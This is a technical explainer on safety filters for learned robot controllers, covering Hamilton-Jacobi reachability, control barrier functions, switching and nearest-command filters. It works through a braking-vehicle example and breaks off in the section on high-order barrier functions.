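# Safety filters for learned controllers: reachability analysis, control barrier functions, predictive filters and shields

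## What a safety filter does, and the terms needed to follow it

A safety filter checks every command a controller sends to a machine and changes any command that would lead to a failure the designer has specified in advance. Engineers have fitted such filters to cars, drones, walking robots and industrial arms. The controller can be a person at a joystick or a conventional program, but much of the recent interest concerns learned controllers. These are policies, usually neural networks, that engineers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a reward) or by imitating recorded behaviour. A learned controller can drive or walk well without any proof of what it will do in situations its training did not cover. The filter makes that proof unnecessary for ruling out the specified failure, because the safety argument depends on the filter and holds whatever the network outputs.

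Control engineers build safety filters from reachability analysis, control barrier functions or predicted backup plans, and reinforcement learning researchers build a related device called a shield. All four approaches use the same few definitions.

### The control loop

A machine under digital control repeats the same cycle many times a second. Sensors take readings, and software uses them to estimate the state, a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that is enough to predict how the machine will behave next. The learned controller reads the state and proposes a command, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. The command goes first to the filter, which uses the same state estimate, and usually a model of the machine, to check whether the command is acceptable. The filter passes an acceptable command unchanged and replaces any other. The actuators then carry out the filter's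 output, and the machine moves.

*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, describes the filter as a function that takes the state and the desired command and always returns a command the machine can execute. The function contains nothing about the task, so an engineer can retrain or replace the learned controller and keep the filter. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, notes that besides a correct calculation, the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no answer.

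### A vehicle that has not crashed but is already lost

For example, suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of the gap s to the wall in metres and the speed v towards the wall in metres per second. The command u is the vehicle's acceleration, between -5 and +5 m/s². The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the present state and command. Here, the gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate u. The controller issues a new command every 0.1 seconds.

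In general the dynamics have a third ingredient. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review that puts the different filter types into one framework, write

next state = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state, u the command and d the disturbance. The disturbance stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind, a worn motor or plain modelling error. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance within an assumed limit, the disturbance bound. For now the braking example has none: the brakes deliver exactly what the command asks for.

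The failure set contains the states that the machine must never enter. For the vehicle, these are the states with s below zero, so stopping with the bumper just touching the wall counts as safe. The designer chooses this set, and the filter protects only against the states in it, so a filter built to avoid the wall will not prevent a skid.

At 10 m/s, the vehicle takes two seconds to stop under full braking. Its average speed over that time is 5 m/s, so it covers 10 metres. More generally, the stopping distance is v²/10. If the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s only 8 metres from the wall, it has not yet hit anything, but no command can prevent a collision. Even if it brakes fully from that instant, it reaches the wall after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at roughly 4.5 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues describe the same problem on a bend, where a steering angle that is wrong for a fraction of a second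 leaves the car on the road but unable to avoid running off it.

A filter that only checked for collisions would therefore step in too late. The filter needs a set of states that the machine can stay inside forever. A set is controlled invariant if some control policy can keep the state in the set for all future time, starting from any state in it. If there are disturbances, the policy must do this for every disturbance within the bound. Hsu and colleagues define a safe set as a controlled invariant set that contains no failures. A filter can't check infinitely many future steps one by one, but if every command keeps the next state inside a safe set, the machine will never reach a failure.

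Safe sets are easy to find and hard to make large. The states in which the vehicle stands still in front of the wall form one, and a vehicle confined to it never goes anywhere. The states with s at least v²/8 form a bigger one, since braking at 4 m/s² is enough to remain in it. The maximal safe set is the largest of all and contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. For a vehicle moving towards the wall, that means

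s ≥ v²/10

while a vehicle that is standing still or backing away is safe at any gap from zero up. The state with 8 metres and 10 m/s falls outside, because it would need 10 metres. The policy that does the saving, here full braking until the vehicle stands still and then staying put, is the fallback policy.

### Monitor, intervention rule and fallback policy

Hsu and colleagues divide every safety filter into three parts. The monitor takes a state and a proposed command and returns a number that is non-negative only if the command is acceptable. The intervention rule determines which command reaches the actuators. The fallback policy, which both of the other parts rely on, gives the system a way to stay safe, though in some filters it is only implicit in the mathematics. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) still uses this division and notes that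 researchers have worked mostly on the safe (fallback) policy and much less on the intervention rule.

For the vehicle, the monitor can compute the gap and speed that the command would produce 0.1 seconds later, then subtract the new stopping distance from the new gap. Suppose the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and the learned controller commands +5, full acceleration. One step later, the gap would be 10.975 metres and the speed 10.5 m/s, and the vehicle would need 11.025 metres to stop. The monitor returns -0.05, so the command fails. If the learned controller had commanded zero acceleration, the gap would be 11 metres and the stopping distance 10 metres, so the command would pass.

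The Universal Safety Filter Theorem of Hsu and colleagues sets one condition on the monitor and one on the intervention rule. The monitor may pass a command, by returning a non-negative number, only if the current state is not a failure and, for every disturbance within the bound, the next state is one from which the fallback policy keeps the system safe forever. The intervention rule must output a command that passes whenever the fallback policy's command would pass. If both conditions hold and the fallback policy's command passes in the starting state, the system never fails, whatever learned controller it uses, including a broken or malicious one.

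This follows by induction over time steps. Suppose that at some step the fallback policy would keep the system safe forever from the current state. If the proposed command passes the monitor, the monitor's condition guarantees that the fallback would still work from the next state. If the command fails, the filter applies the fallback's command instead, and the next state is one step along a trajectory that was already safe. In both cases the supposition holds at the next step. Since it holds at the start by assumption, it holds at every step. The filter only needs the fallback to remain available, so the fallback may never run.

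Read literally, the two conditions leave a small gap in this argument. They allow a monitor so conservative that it rejects the fallback's command in a state where the fallback would work, and the intervention rule can then output any command. The induction above avoids this by having the filter apply the fallback whenever a command fails the check. The concrete filters that Hsu and colleagues derive from the theorem are all built to avoid the problem.

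One of those concrete filters is close to the braking example. A robot drives through an unmapped but unmoving environment, and its sensors gradually add to the region it knows to be free. If a command would leave the robot unable to stop within that region, the filter rejects it and brakes instead. The known free region only grows, so a stop that was possible before a new measurement is still possible after it, and the theorem applies. The driving filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) also monitors the stopping margin, the room that would be left if the vehicle began braking now, but when the margin falls below a threshold, it mixes the policy's command with braking instead of switching over completely. The theorem also covers failures other than collisions. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to rules about the order and timing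 of events by counting as a failure any history after which the rule can no longer be satisfied.

The proof is short because the monitor's condition already assumes nearly everything that is hard to show. Most of the technical work on safety filters goes into finding a fallback policy and showing that it works from the states in question under the real disturbances.

### Two meanings of minimal intervention

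Almost every paper on the subject says its filter interferes as little as possible with the learned controller. This can mean that the filter acts only when it must, or that it changes the command as little as it can, and authors do not always distinguish the two. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, uses the first meaning in describing a minimally invasive filter as "one that only engages when absolutely necessary to ensure safety", and gives the example of a human driver whose commands stay untouched as long as the driving is safe. The standard formula in the same thesis fits the second meaning, because it finds the allowed command nearest to the desired one. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, also use "minimally invasive" in this second sense.

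Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it changes a command only when the command would take the system out of the maximal safe set. They prove that such a filter exists and that the best controller acting through it performs as well as the best controller that respects the safety requirement by itself. They add that nobody can compute this filter for most robots of practical interest. Their definition does not specify which safe command the filter should substitute.

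Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 metres, and the learned controller commands zero acceleration. After one step the gap would be 9.5 metres, half a metre too short to stop in, so the perfect filter must act. Any command from -5 to about -2.5 m/s² keeps the vehicle in the maximal safe set. A filter that switches to its fallback policy outputs -5, and one that picks the nearest safe command outputs about -2.5. Both act only when necessary, but the second changes the controller's command by only about half as much. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) build both kinds of filter from a single computed safe set, and prefer the nearest-command version where abrupt switching would make the machine jitter.

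A filter can also make the smallest change and still act too early. Suppose the designer relies on only 4 m/s² of braking and uses the smaller safe set, s ≥ v²/8. At a gap of 13 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, a command of zero would reduce the gap to 12 metres at the next step, below the required 12.5. The filter instead outputs about -2 m/s², the command closest to zero that keeps the vehicle in this set. The perfect filter would have let the vehicle coast for three more steps.

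Two recent papers measure when a filter intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each leaves the command unchanged. A larger set means fewer interventions. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) gives each filter a number for how restrictive it is, which is zero if the filter overrides the command only when no safe continuation exists.

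A larger correction can be better than a smaller one. In the example at 10.5 metres, full braking keeps the half metre of spare room, while the gentler correction uses it up in one step, after which only full braking is safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports a similar result for a task where danger depends on how close the robot's payload comes to a hazard. Filters that stayed near the policy's command left considerably more residual hazard than a filter that retreated, with no measurable gain in task success. The result comes from one kind of hazard, but the geometry behind it is general. The safe command nearest to the policy's command tends to lie on the edge of what is safe.

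A filter that makes the smallest change at each instant can still make a larger total change than necessary over a whole run. Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that minimises the total deviation from the desired commands over all time, and they compare it with practical filters on a simulated inverted pendulum. The desired torque swings between its two extremes for six seconds and would break the limits on angle and speed. The practical filters correct it repeatedly. The ideal filter overrides it only during roughly the first two seconds, which puts the pendulum in a position from which every later command can pass unchanged. Its total deviation is far lower than that of any other filter tested, but it requires all the future commands in advance, which a real filter does not have.

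Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, calls the usual nearest-command filters "myopically optimal" for this reason. He shows that, without disturbances, doubling the correction makes such a filter optimal over an infinite horizon, for an objective that rewards both distance from danger and closeness to the desired command. Doubling the correction also makes the filter more conservative. "Minimal" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it means the fewest interventions, the smallest change now, or the smallest change in total.

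### Origins

*Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) traces the mathematics of worst-case safety to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where Isaacs sketched a theory of chases between two opposed players in November 1951. His memoranda, including *Differential Games II* (Isaacs, 1954), remained internal until his book appeared in 1965. In a safety problem, the controller is the evader, the disturbance is the pursuer, and capture means entering the failure set. The idea of backing up an untrusted controller with a trusted one came separately, from software engineering. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described Simplex, which let factories install new control software without stopping production, with an optional safety controller standing by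 in case the new code misbehaved. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) later gave the real example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older and well-understood control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

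Barrier functions go back further, to a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in German in 1942 and Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. The theorem concerns a set described by a smooth function that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. Under mild conditions, the system stays in the set exactly when the function never decreases at the edge. Nagumo's systems had no command to choose. Wieland and Allgöwer gave the first definition of a control barrier function, which required that some command could keep the function from decreasing. Ames and colleagues found that condition stronger than necessary. In the version that Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced in 2014, the function may decrease, but more slowly the closer the system is to the edge. Krstic regards the other half of that work, the correction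 that changes the desired command least, as its most influential legacy.

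## Computing the states from which failure can still be avoided

The stopping-distance formula gives the braking vehicle's maximal safe set directly, but most machines have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the maximal safe set numerically from the dynamics, the failure set and the limits on command and disturbance. It also produces the best fallback policy. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, note that the method handles general nonlinear dynamics and safe sets of any shape, but that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

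### A margin for every state

The procedure starts from a margin function g(x), which is negative in the failure set and non-negative everywhere else. A common choice is the distance to the boundary of the failure set, with a minus sign for states inside it. For the vehicle, g is the gap s. The function describes only the present, so a vehicle 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has a margin of 8 even though it can no longer avoid the collision.

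The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the controller keeps the margin as large as it can and the disturbance makes it as small as it can. If V is 3 for some state of the vehicle, the best control can keep the vehicle at least 3 metres from the wall forever. If V is negative, the worst disturbance within the bound will cause a failure whatever the controller does.

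This replaces a yes-or-no question with a numerical one. Isaacs used "game of kind" for a contest that one side wins and the other loses, and "game of degree" for a contest over a number. Hsu and colleagues recount that he showed a game of kind can be solved as a game of degree. For example, an evader who maximises the smallest distance the pursuer ever gets to will escape whenever escape is possible.

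The disturbance may depend on the command just chosen, which gives it an advantage over the controller. Suppose a drone hovers midway between two walls and can move one metre left or right, while a gust can push it one metre left or right. If the gust comes second, it can always push the drone further the same way, leaving it two metres off centre, whereas a drone that moved second could always cancel the gust. Real wind doesn't react to commands, but a guarantee has to cover every possible disturbance, and Bansal and colleagues point out that one of these will happen to be the worst for the command chosen.

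### Working backwards from the end

The procedure computes V by starting at the end of a time horizon of H steps and moving back one step at a time. At the end there is no future left, so V_H(x) = g(x). For every earlier step k,

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V_(k+1)(f(x, u, d)) }

For each command u, the inner minimum finds the lowest value that any disturbance d can produce at the next state, f(x, u, d). The maximum then selects the command with the highest worst-case value. The outer minimum takes the smaller of that value and the present margin, so that a failure now counts even if later states would be safe.

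For the vehicle at 8 metres and 10 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the value at the end of the horizon is 8. One step earlier it is 7.025, the gap left after one step of full braking. It falls to 0.5 ten steps back, -0.4 twelve steps back and -2 twenty steps back. After that it stops changing, because two seconds of braking bring the vehicle to rest. The value of -2 means that the vehicle is 2 metres short of the distance it needs to stop.

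Without the outer minimum, the result would depend only on the final state. The equations of motion do not contain the wall, so a vehicle that kept accelerating backwards at 5 m/s² would pass through the wall, stop 2 metres behind it and return to its starting point after four seconds, with a final gap of 8 metres. Safety therefore requires computing the backward reachable tube, the states from which the system fails at some time within the horizon. Bansal and colleagues distinguish this from the backward reachable set, the states from which the system is in failure at exactly the final time.

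The recursion has converged when another step back changes no value, and its limit is V. The maximal safe set contains exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0. The best fallback policy picks the command that maximises the worst-case V of the next state.

We can find V by hand for the braking example because there is no disturbance and full braking gives the largest possible gap at every later moment. After t seconds of full braking, the gap is s - vt + 2.5t². It is smallest when the vehicle stops, at t = v/5, and is then s - v²/10. So V equals s - v²/10 for a vehicle moving towards the wall and s for one that is standing still or backing away. Setting V ≥ 0 gives s ≥ v²/10, as before.

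The fallback policy is again full braking. After the vehicle stops, however, the formula for the policy would make it reverse away from the wall as fast as it could, because a larger gap always gives a higher value. The designer may not want this. Borquez and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simulated blimp, whose computed safety controller steered as far from the obstacles as possible without regard to its destination. A filter avoids this by handing control back as soon as the learned controller's command is acceptable again.

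### What the continuous-time equation adds

The recursion checks the margin only at the time steps. In the braking example the gap can shrink a little further between two steps, by up to 6 millimetres, and with faster machines or slower computers the error can be serious. The continuous-time version leaves no such gaps. Once V has settled, it satisfies

0 = min{ g(x) - V(x), max over u of min over d of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d) }

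where f is now the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the gradient, the list of slopes of V along each state variable. The product of the two is the rate at which V changes along the machine's path. This is a form of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, from which the method takes its name. In states where V is lower than the present margin, the equation requires that the best command can just hold V constant against the worst disturbance.

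The vehicle's V passes this test. When the vehicle moves towards the wall, V has slope 1 with respect to the gap and slope -v/5 with respect to the speed. The gap changes at the rate -v and the speed at the rate u, so V changes at the rate -v - vu/5. Full braking, u = -5, makes this rate exactly zero, and any weaker braking makes it negative. The command u enters this rate only multiplied by a slope of V, so the best command always lies at one of its limits. Engineers call this bang-bang control, and it occurs whenever the command enters the dynamics linearly and each of its components has its own fixed limits.

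The gradient makes it quick to find the best command, but it doesn't exist everywhere. Borquez and colleagues give the example of a car driving straight at an obstacle. At the last moment, a hard left turn and a hard right turn are equally good, and V has a kink there, so its slope with respect to heading is undefined. Standard solvers rely on a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which allows such kinks. A filter that needs the slope can use the slope just to either side of the kink. In the simulation by Borquez and colleagues, both choices kept the car safe.

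### The switching filter and chattering

Once V is known, the filter predicts the next state under the proposed command and the worst disturbance. If V is non-negative at that state, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, it applies the fallback policy. Up to numerical error, this is a perfect filter in the sense of Hsu and colleagues.

Suppose the vehicle starts 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of +1 m/s² at every step. The table lists the steps at which the filter's decision changes.

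| Step | State before the step | State that +1 m/s² would lead to | Stopping distance there | Filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 m, 10.0 m/s | 11.00 m, 10.1 m/s | 10.20 m | +1 m/s² |
| 2 | 11.00 m, 10.1 m/s | 9.98 m, 10.2 m/s | 10.40 m | -5 m/s² |
| 10 | 4.52 m, 6.1 m/s | 3.90 m, 6.2 m/s | 3.84 m | +1 m/s² |
| 11 | 3.90 m, 6.2 m/s | 3.28 m, 6.3 m/s | 3.97 m | -5 m/s² |
| 23 | 0.06 m, 0.2 m/s | 0.04 m, 0.3 m/s | 0.01 m | +1 m/s² |

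The filter passes the first command. The second would leave the vehicle with 0.42 metres less than it needs to stop, so the filter brakes fully and keeps braking for eight steps. Full braking holds V constant at 0.79, while the amount of V that one step of acceleration uses up shrinks with the speed. At 6.1 m/s, V is large enough for a single step of acceleration, which the filter allows before braking for another twelve steps. From step 24 on, for as long as the controller commands +1, the vehicle rocks back and forth a few centimetres from the wall, with jolts of full braking at intervals that alternate between five and seven steps.

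This rapid alternation is called chattering. The vehicle never hits the wall, but the ride would be very uncomfortable and the brakes would wear out. Chattering happens when the controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set and the filter can apply only no correction or the strongest one.

A filter can reduce chattering by holding each override for a minimum time. Wabersich and colleagues use 0.01 seconds in their pendulum simulation. They note that a short hold may still chatter, while a long one means the desired command is rarely used. The filter can instead choose the safe command nearest to the proposed one. In step 2 that would be about -1.05 m/s², and the vehicle would then brake steadily until it stopped at the wall. A third option is to limit how fast V may fall, so that the correction builds up gradually, much as it does with a control barrier function.

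Borquez and colleagues compared all three kinds of response (full override, nearest command and gradual correction) on a small wheeled robot driving among obstacles at 0.3 m/s. The robot did not collide under any of the filters. The full override forced the sharpest possible turns and used the most control effort. The nearest-command filter was smoother. The gradual filter kept the largest distance from the obstacles when they tuned it cautiously, though it also had to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

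In their simulations, the switching filter let the blimp cut slightly into the obstacles because it waited for V to reach zero at the present state before acting, which is too late with finite time steps. In the braking example, V is still 0.79 before the second command, so a filter of this type would let the command through, and the vehicle would then be unable to stop in time. Switching when V falls to a positive threshold ε fixes this. Any set of states with V ≥ ε is also controlled invariant, so the guarantee still holds in a smaller set, and the buffer also allows for numerical error in V. For the robot, an ε of 0.05 was enough. At 10 m/s and ten steps a second, one command of full acceleration lowers the vehicle's V by 2.05 metres, so ε would have to be about 2 metres. Checking the predicted next state, as in the table, avoids the need for most of that margin.

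### Why grids stop at about six state variables

A computer can't store V for every possible state, so the standard method stores it at the points of a grid over the state space and interpolates between them. With 100 points per axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the vehicle's two state variables, a million for three variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. A trillion values take up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and the computation has to update all of them at every step back in time. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, while a simple drone model has ten.

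The method works well below the limit. Wabersich and colleagues computed V for their pendulum on a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. The three-variable grid for the wheeled robot had about five million points, spaced 2 centimetres apart in position.

Graphics processors have since made small problems fast to solve. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) recomputed the unsafe states for a chase between two vehicles 112 times a second on a single workstation card. That problem had three state variables and a grid with 51 points per axis. For a four-variable chase, they reached 61 times a second, but with only 31 points per axis. At that resolution, an axis spanning 20 metres would have points 0.67 metres apart. With 51 points per axis, the four-variable rate dropped to 4.5 times a second.

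Recomputing V during operation is useful because a set computed beforehand is valid only for the conditions assumed then. For example, a car could update its safe set when the road turns icy. Weekly and Bayen mention this use but leave testing it as a safety filter to future work. Their closed-loop demonstration sends simulated drones to wildfires. They also state that the exponential growth is unchanged and that other methods are still needed for more than four variables.

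### Splitting the problem or starting from an old answer

Decomposition splits a system into parts small enough to compute on a grid. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) uses a ten-variable drone model that separates into two groups of four variables, one for each horizontal direction, and one group of two for height. At 100 points per axis, the full grid would need 10²⁰ values, while the three parts together need about 200 million. The separation is possible because the model assumes that the drone stays close to hovering, so its horizontal acceleration depends on its tilt and not on its thrust. Even an exact result for this model is therefore accurate for a real drone only to the extent that the drone stays close to hovering.

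If the parts do influence each other, an engineer can still separate them by treating the variables left out as disturbances. The result is conservative, because the worst case then includes behaviour that the real machine would never show. How conservative it is depends on the variable. If we treated the vehicle's speed as a disturbance of up to 10 m/s instead of as part of the state, the brakes would have no effect in the model, and no gap would count as safe forever. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that let the designer remove some of this conservatism by using more computing time.

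A warm start also saves time when conditions change, by beginning the recursion from the previously computed V instead of from g. Herbert and colleagues prove that the result after convergence never exceeds the true V, so it never labels an unsafe state safe. They also prove that the result is exact if the starting values are at least as high as the new V everywhere, which is true whenever conditions have become worse, for example through weaker brakes, stronger wind or a larger failure set.

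If conditions have improved, the old values are too low. The recursion usually raises them to the correct values, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose every grid point starts at -100, lower than any margin on the grid. Every next state then also has the value -100, so the recursion keeps returning -100, and the filter would treat failure as unavoidable from every state. Herbert and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of failure using a starting function whose slopes were wrong everywhere. With more realistic starting values, they nearly always recovered the exact answer.

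Whether the filter can safely use V before the computation has finished depends on how the vehicle has changed. If its brakes weaken from 5 to 4 m/s², then under the old V, 10 metres still counts as enough to stop from 10 m/s, although the vehicle now needs 12.5. As V is recomputed, its values fall towards the correct ones, and until they settle the filter may accept commands that lead to a crash. If the brakes have improved, the values rise instead, and the filter can safely use every intermediate result.

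The gain in speed is modest. When the drone's mass rose by 5% and the bound on horizontal wind rose by 50%, the warm start took 2.8 hours and a fresh computation took 3.7. When both fell slightly, the two methods took almost the same time. On a two-variable test problem with the same structure as the braking example, the warm start was nearly three times as fast after the disturbance bound grew, but took about twice as long after it shrank. For problems small enough for Weekly and Bayen's solver, computing from scratch each time is simpler.

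### Keeping a goal within reach

A safety filter is satisfied if the vehicle never moves. A liveness filter instead makes sure that the machine can still reach a goal by a deadline, and overrides any command that would make this impossible. Borquez and colleagues build it with almost the same recursion. Let l(x) be the distance to the goal region, zero or negative inside it. The value is now the smallest distance to the goal that the controller can secure before the deadline:

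L_k(x) = min{ l(x), min over u of max over d of L_(k+1)(f(x, u, d)) }

The controller now minimizes the distance and the disturbance maximizes it, the reverse of their earlier roles. The filter accepts a command if L is at most zero at the next state. Unlike the safety value, which usually converges as the time horizon grows, L depends on the time left, because a goal within reach now may be out of reach a second later.

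Suppose the vehicle is standing 12 metres from the wall and has to get within 2 metres of it. At full acceleration it covers the 10 metres in two seconds, so a liveness filter lets it stand idle until two seconds remain. But it would then arrive at 10 m/s, which is too fast to stop in the remaining 2 metres. To be able to stop in time, it has to accelerate to about 7.7 m/s and then brake, and covering the 10 metres this way takes about 2.2 seconds.

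If 2.1 seconds remain, the vehicle can still avoid the wall or reach the goal, but not both. Two filters computed separately would both accept this state. The designer has to compute the two requirements together, by restricting the recursion for L to commands that keep the vehicle in the maximal safe set. Bansal and colleagues use the term reach-avoid set for the states from which a system can reach its target without breaking a constraint on the way.

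Borquez and colleagues tested liveness filters alone on a simulated rocket that had one second to reach a landing pad. The model has six state variables, so they approximated the value function with a neural network. The rocket's own planner missed the pad. With the switching filter, the rocket ended slightly outside the pad, again because the filter acted one time step too late. Switching a little earlier, at a margin of 0.1, brought the rocket onto the pad.

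## Correcting each command with a control barrier function

A control barrier function (CBF) limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as the margin gets smaller. The filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than a switching filter, which leaves the learned controller's commands unchanged until the margin is almost gone and then overrides them completely. The safe set doesn't have to be the maximal one, and an engineer can often write down a suitable function by hand. This avoids the grid and its limit of about six state variables.

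### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

Let h(x) be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Ames and colleagues call h a control barrier function if, in every state under consideration, some allowed command u achieves

dh/dt ≥ -α(h)

Here α is a class-K function, which means it is strictly increasing and zero at zero. It is usually linear, α(h) = αh, where the α on the right is a positive constant. If that constant is 1 per second, h may fall at up to 2 metres per second when h is 2 metres, but at only 0.1 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres. On the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, h may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition.

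With a straight line, the condition lets h fall no faster than exponentially, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(-αt) and never reaches zero if it starts out positive. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the set, h becomes negative and must rise again to satisfy the same inequality. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage. They also show conversely that if some controller can keep the system in a closed and bounded set with a smooth edge, the function describing that set meets the condition for some α. The condition therefore excludes no safe set of this kind, but finding one is difficult.

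For the braking vehicle we can use the safety value function from the previous section, h = s - v²/10. While the vehicle moves towards the wall, h changes at the rate -v - vu/5, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 5αh/v - 5

A vehicle that is backing away meets the condition with any command. The table gives the highest acceleration allowed at 10 m/s.

| Gap | h | Limit for α = 1 | Limit for α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
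| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 20 m/s² (no restriction) |
| 12 m | 2 m | -4 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | -5 m/s² | -5 m/s² |
| 8 m | -2 m | -6 m/s² (impossible) | -10 m/s² (impossible) |

The proof also requires the filter's output to vary continuously with the state, without arbitrarily steep changes. This matters when the vehicle is stationary with its bumper touching the wall. No command changes h at that instant, so the inequality alone would allow full acceleration into the wall. Continuity rules this out because the vehicle must brake fully at even the slightest forward speed on the edge of the set. A vehicle that starts with a positive h never reaches that stationary state at the wall in finite time.

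### Finding the nearest allowed command

Many machines are control-affine, which means that the command enters the dynamics linearly:

dx/dt = a(x) + B(x)u

The term a(x) describes how the state changes with zero command, and B(x) describes what the command adds. Both can be complicated functions of the state, but the filter evaluates them at a specific state estimate, so they are known numbers when it runs. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·a + (∇h·B)u, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u.

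The filter looks for the command closest to the desired one, u_des, that satisfies the inequality:

minimise |u - u_des|² over u
subject to ∇h·a + (∇h·B)u ≥ -α(h), with u within its limits

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers handle small ones fast enough to run at every control step. With a single barrier condition and no limits on the command, the filter doesn't even need a solver. Write b for ∇h·B and let

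η = ∇h·a + b·u_des + α(h)

be the amount by which the desired command satisfies the condition. If η is zero or positive, the command passes unchanged. If η is negative, the output is

u = u_des - ηb/|b|²

which moves the command the shortest distance that makes the condition hold. Suppose the controller commands +1 m/s² at 12 metres and 10 m/s, with α = 1. Then ∇h·a is -10, b is -2 and α(h) is 2, so η is -10. The output is 1 - 5 = -4 m/s², as in the table. On a machine with several actuators, the designer can weight the objective so that, for example, the filter prefers braking to steering.

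When a controller always commanded +1, the switching filter alternated between full braking and acceleration. With α = 1 and continuous updates, the barrier filter instead brakes at between 4 and 4.4 m/s² for the first two seconds, then eases off as the vehicle slowly approaches the wall. Wabersich and colleagues saw the same improvement on their simulated pendulum, where the filtered torque jumped only when the desired torque did. However, the ellipse they chose as the safe set was notably smaller than the set they computed by reachability analysis.

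### What the choice of α trades

If the learned controller coasts towards the wall at 10 m/s, the filter starts braking 20 metres from the wall with α = 1 and 12 metres from it with α = 5. A perfect filter would let it coast until it was 10 metres away. With α = 1, the braking builds up slowly, peaks at about 3.7 m/s² and then fades, so some braking power always stays in reserve. With α = 5, it reaches 4.5 m/s² within half a second and then rises to nearly 5. A small α gives a smooth ride and some room for error, but it overrides many commands that were safe.

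In *When are safety filters safe?* (2025), Choi, Tomlin and colleagues summarise the trade-off in the same way: higher values of α restrict the controller less but make the filter more short-sighted. Zhao, Yan and colleagues write nearly the opposite in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (2025), that small values weaken the enforcement of safety and large ones can leave the program without a solution. This can't be right for the basic condition inside the safe set, since a larger α allows every command that a smaller one allows. It is correct outside the set, where h is negative and a larger α requires a faster return. At 8 metres, α = 1 requires 6 m/s² of braking and α = 5 requires 10 m/s².

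A very large α can also make the filter unsafe when the controller holds each command for a full time step. With α = 10, the limit at 12 metres and 10 m/s is +5, so the filter would pass full acceleration. If the vehicle holds that command for 0.1 seconds, h drops to -0.05 metres and the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The guarantee assumes that the filter updates continuously, so a digital controller needs a tighter condition, which a later section covers together with disturbances.

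### When the command does not appear

The simpler choice h = s, the gap itself, does not work because the gap changes at the rate -v whatever the command. The condition becomes v ≤ αs, and no choice of u can change whether this holds at a given moment. The brakes act directly on the speed and affect the gap only later, through the speed.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. It is two for s and one for s - v²/10. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, introduce the problem of high relative degree using the example of a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The problem is common in robotics because motors produce forces, most safety requirements concern positions, and a force changes a position only after two integrations.

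Xiao and Belta's solution, the high-order control barrier function, applies the barrier condition twice. First, define a second function

ψ = dh/dt + α₁(h)

If ψ stays non-negative, h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition and stays non-negative too. Since dh/dt contains the speed, the command appears in the derivative of ψ, and the filter can enforce

dψ/dt ≥ -α₂(ψ)

For a higher relative degree, the designer repeats the first step. The final condition is still linear in the command, so the same quadratic program works. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (2026) uses ordinary barrier functions for first-order dynamics and high-order ones for second-order dynamics.

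For the vehicle with h = s and straight lines for both functions, ψ is α₁s - v, and the limit on the command is

u ≤ α₁α₂s - (α₁ + α₂)v

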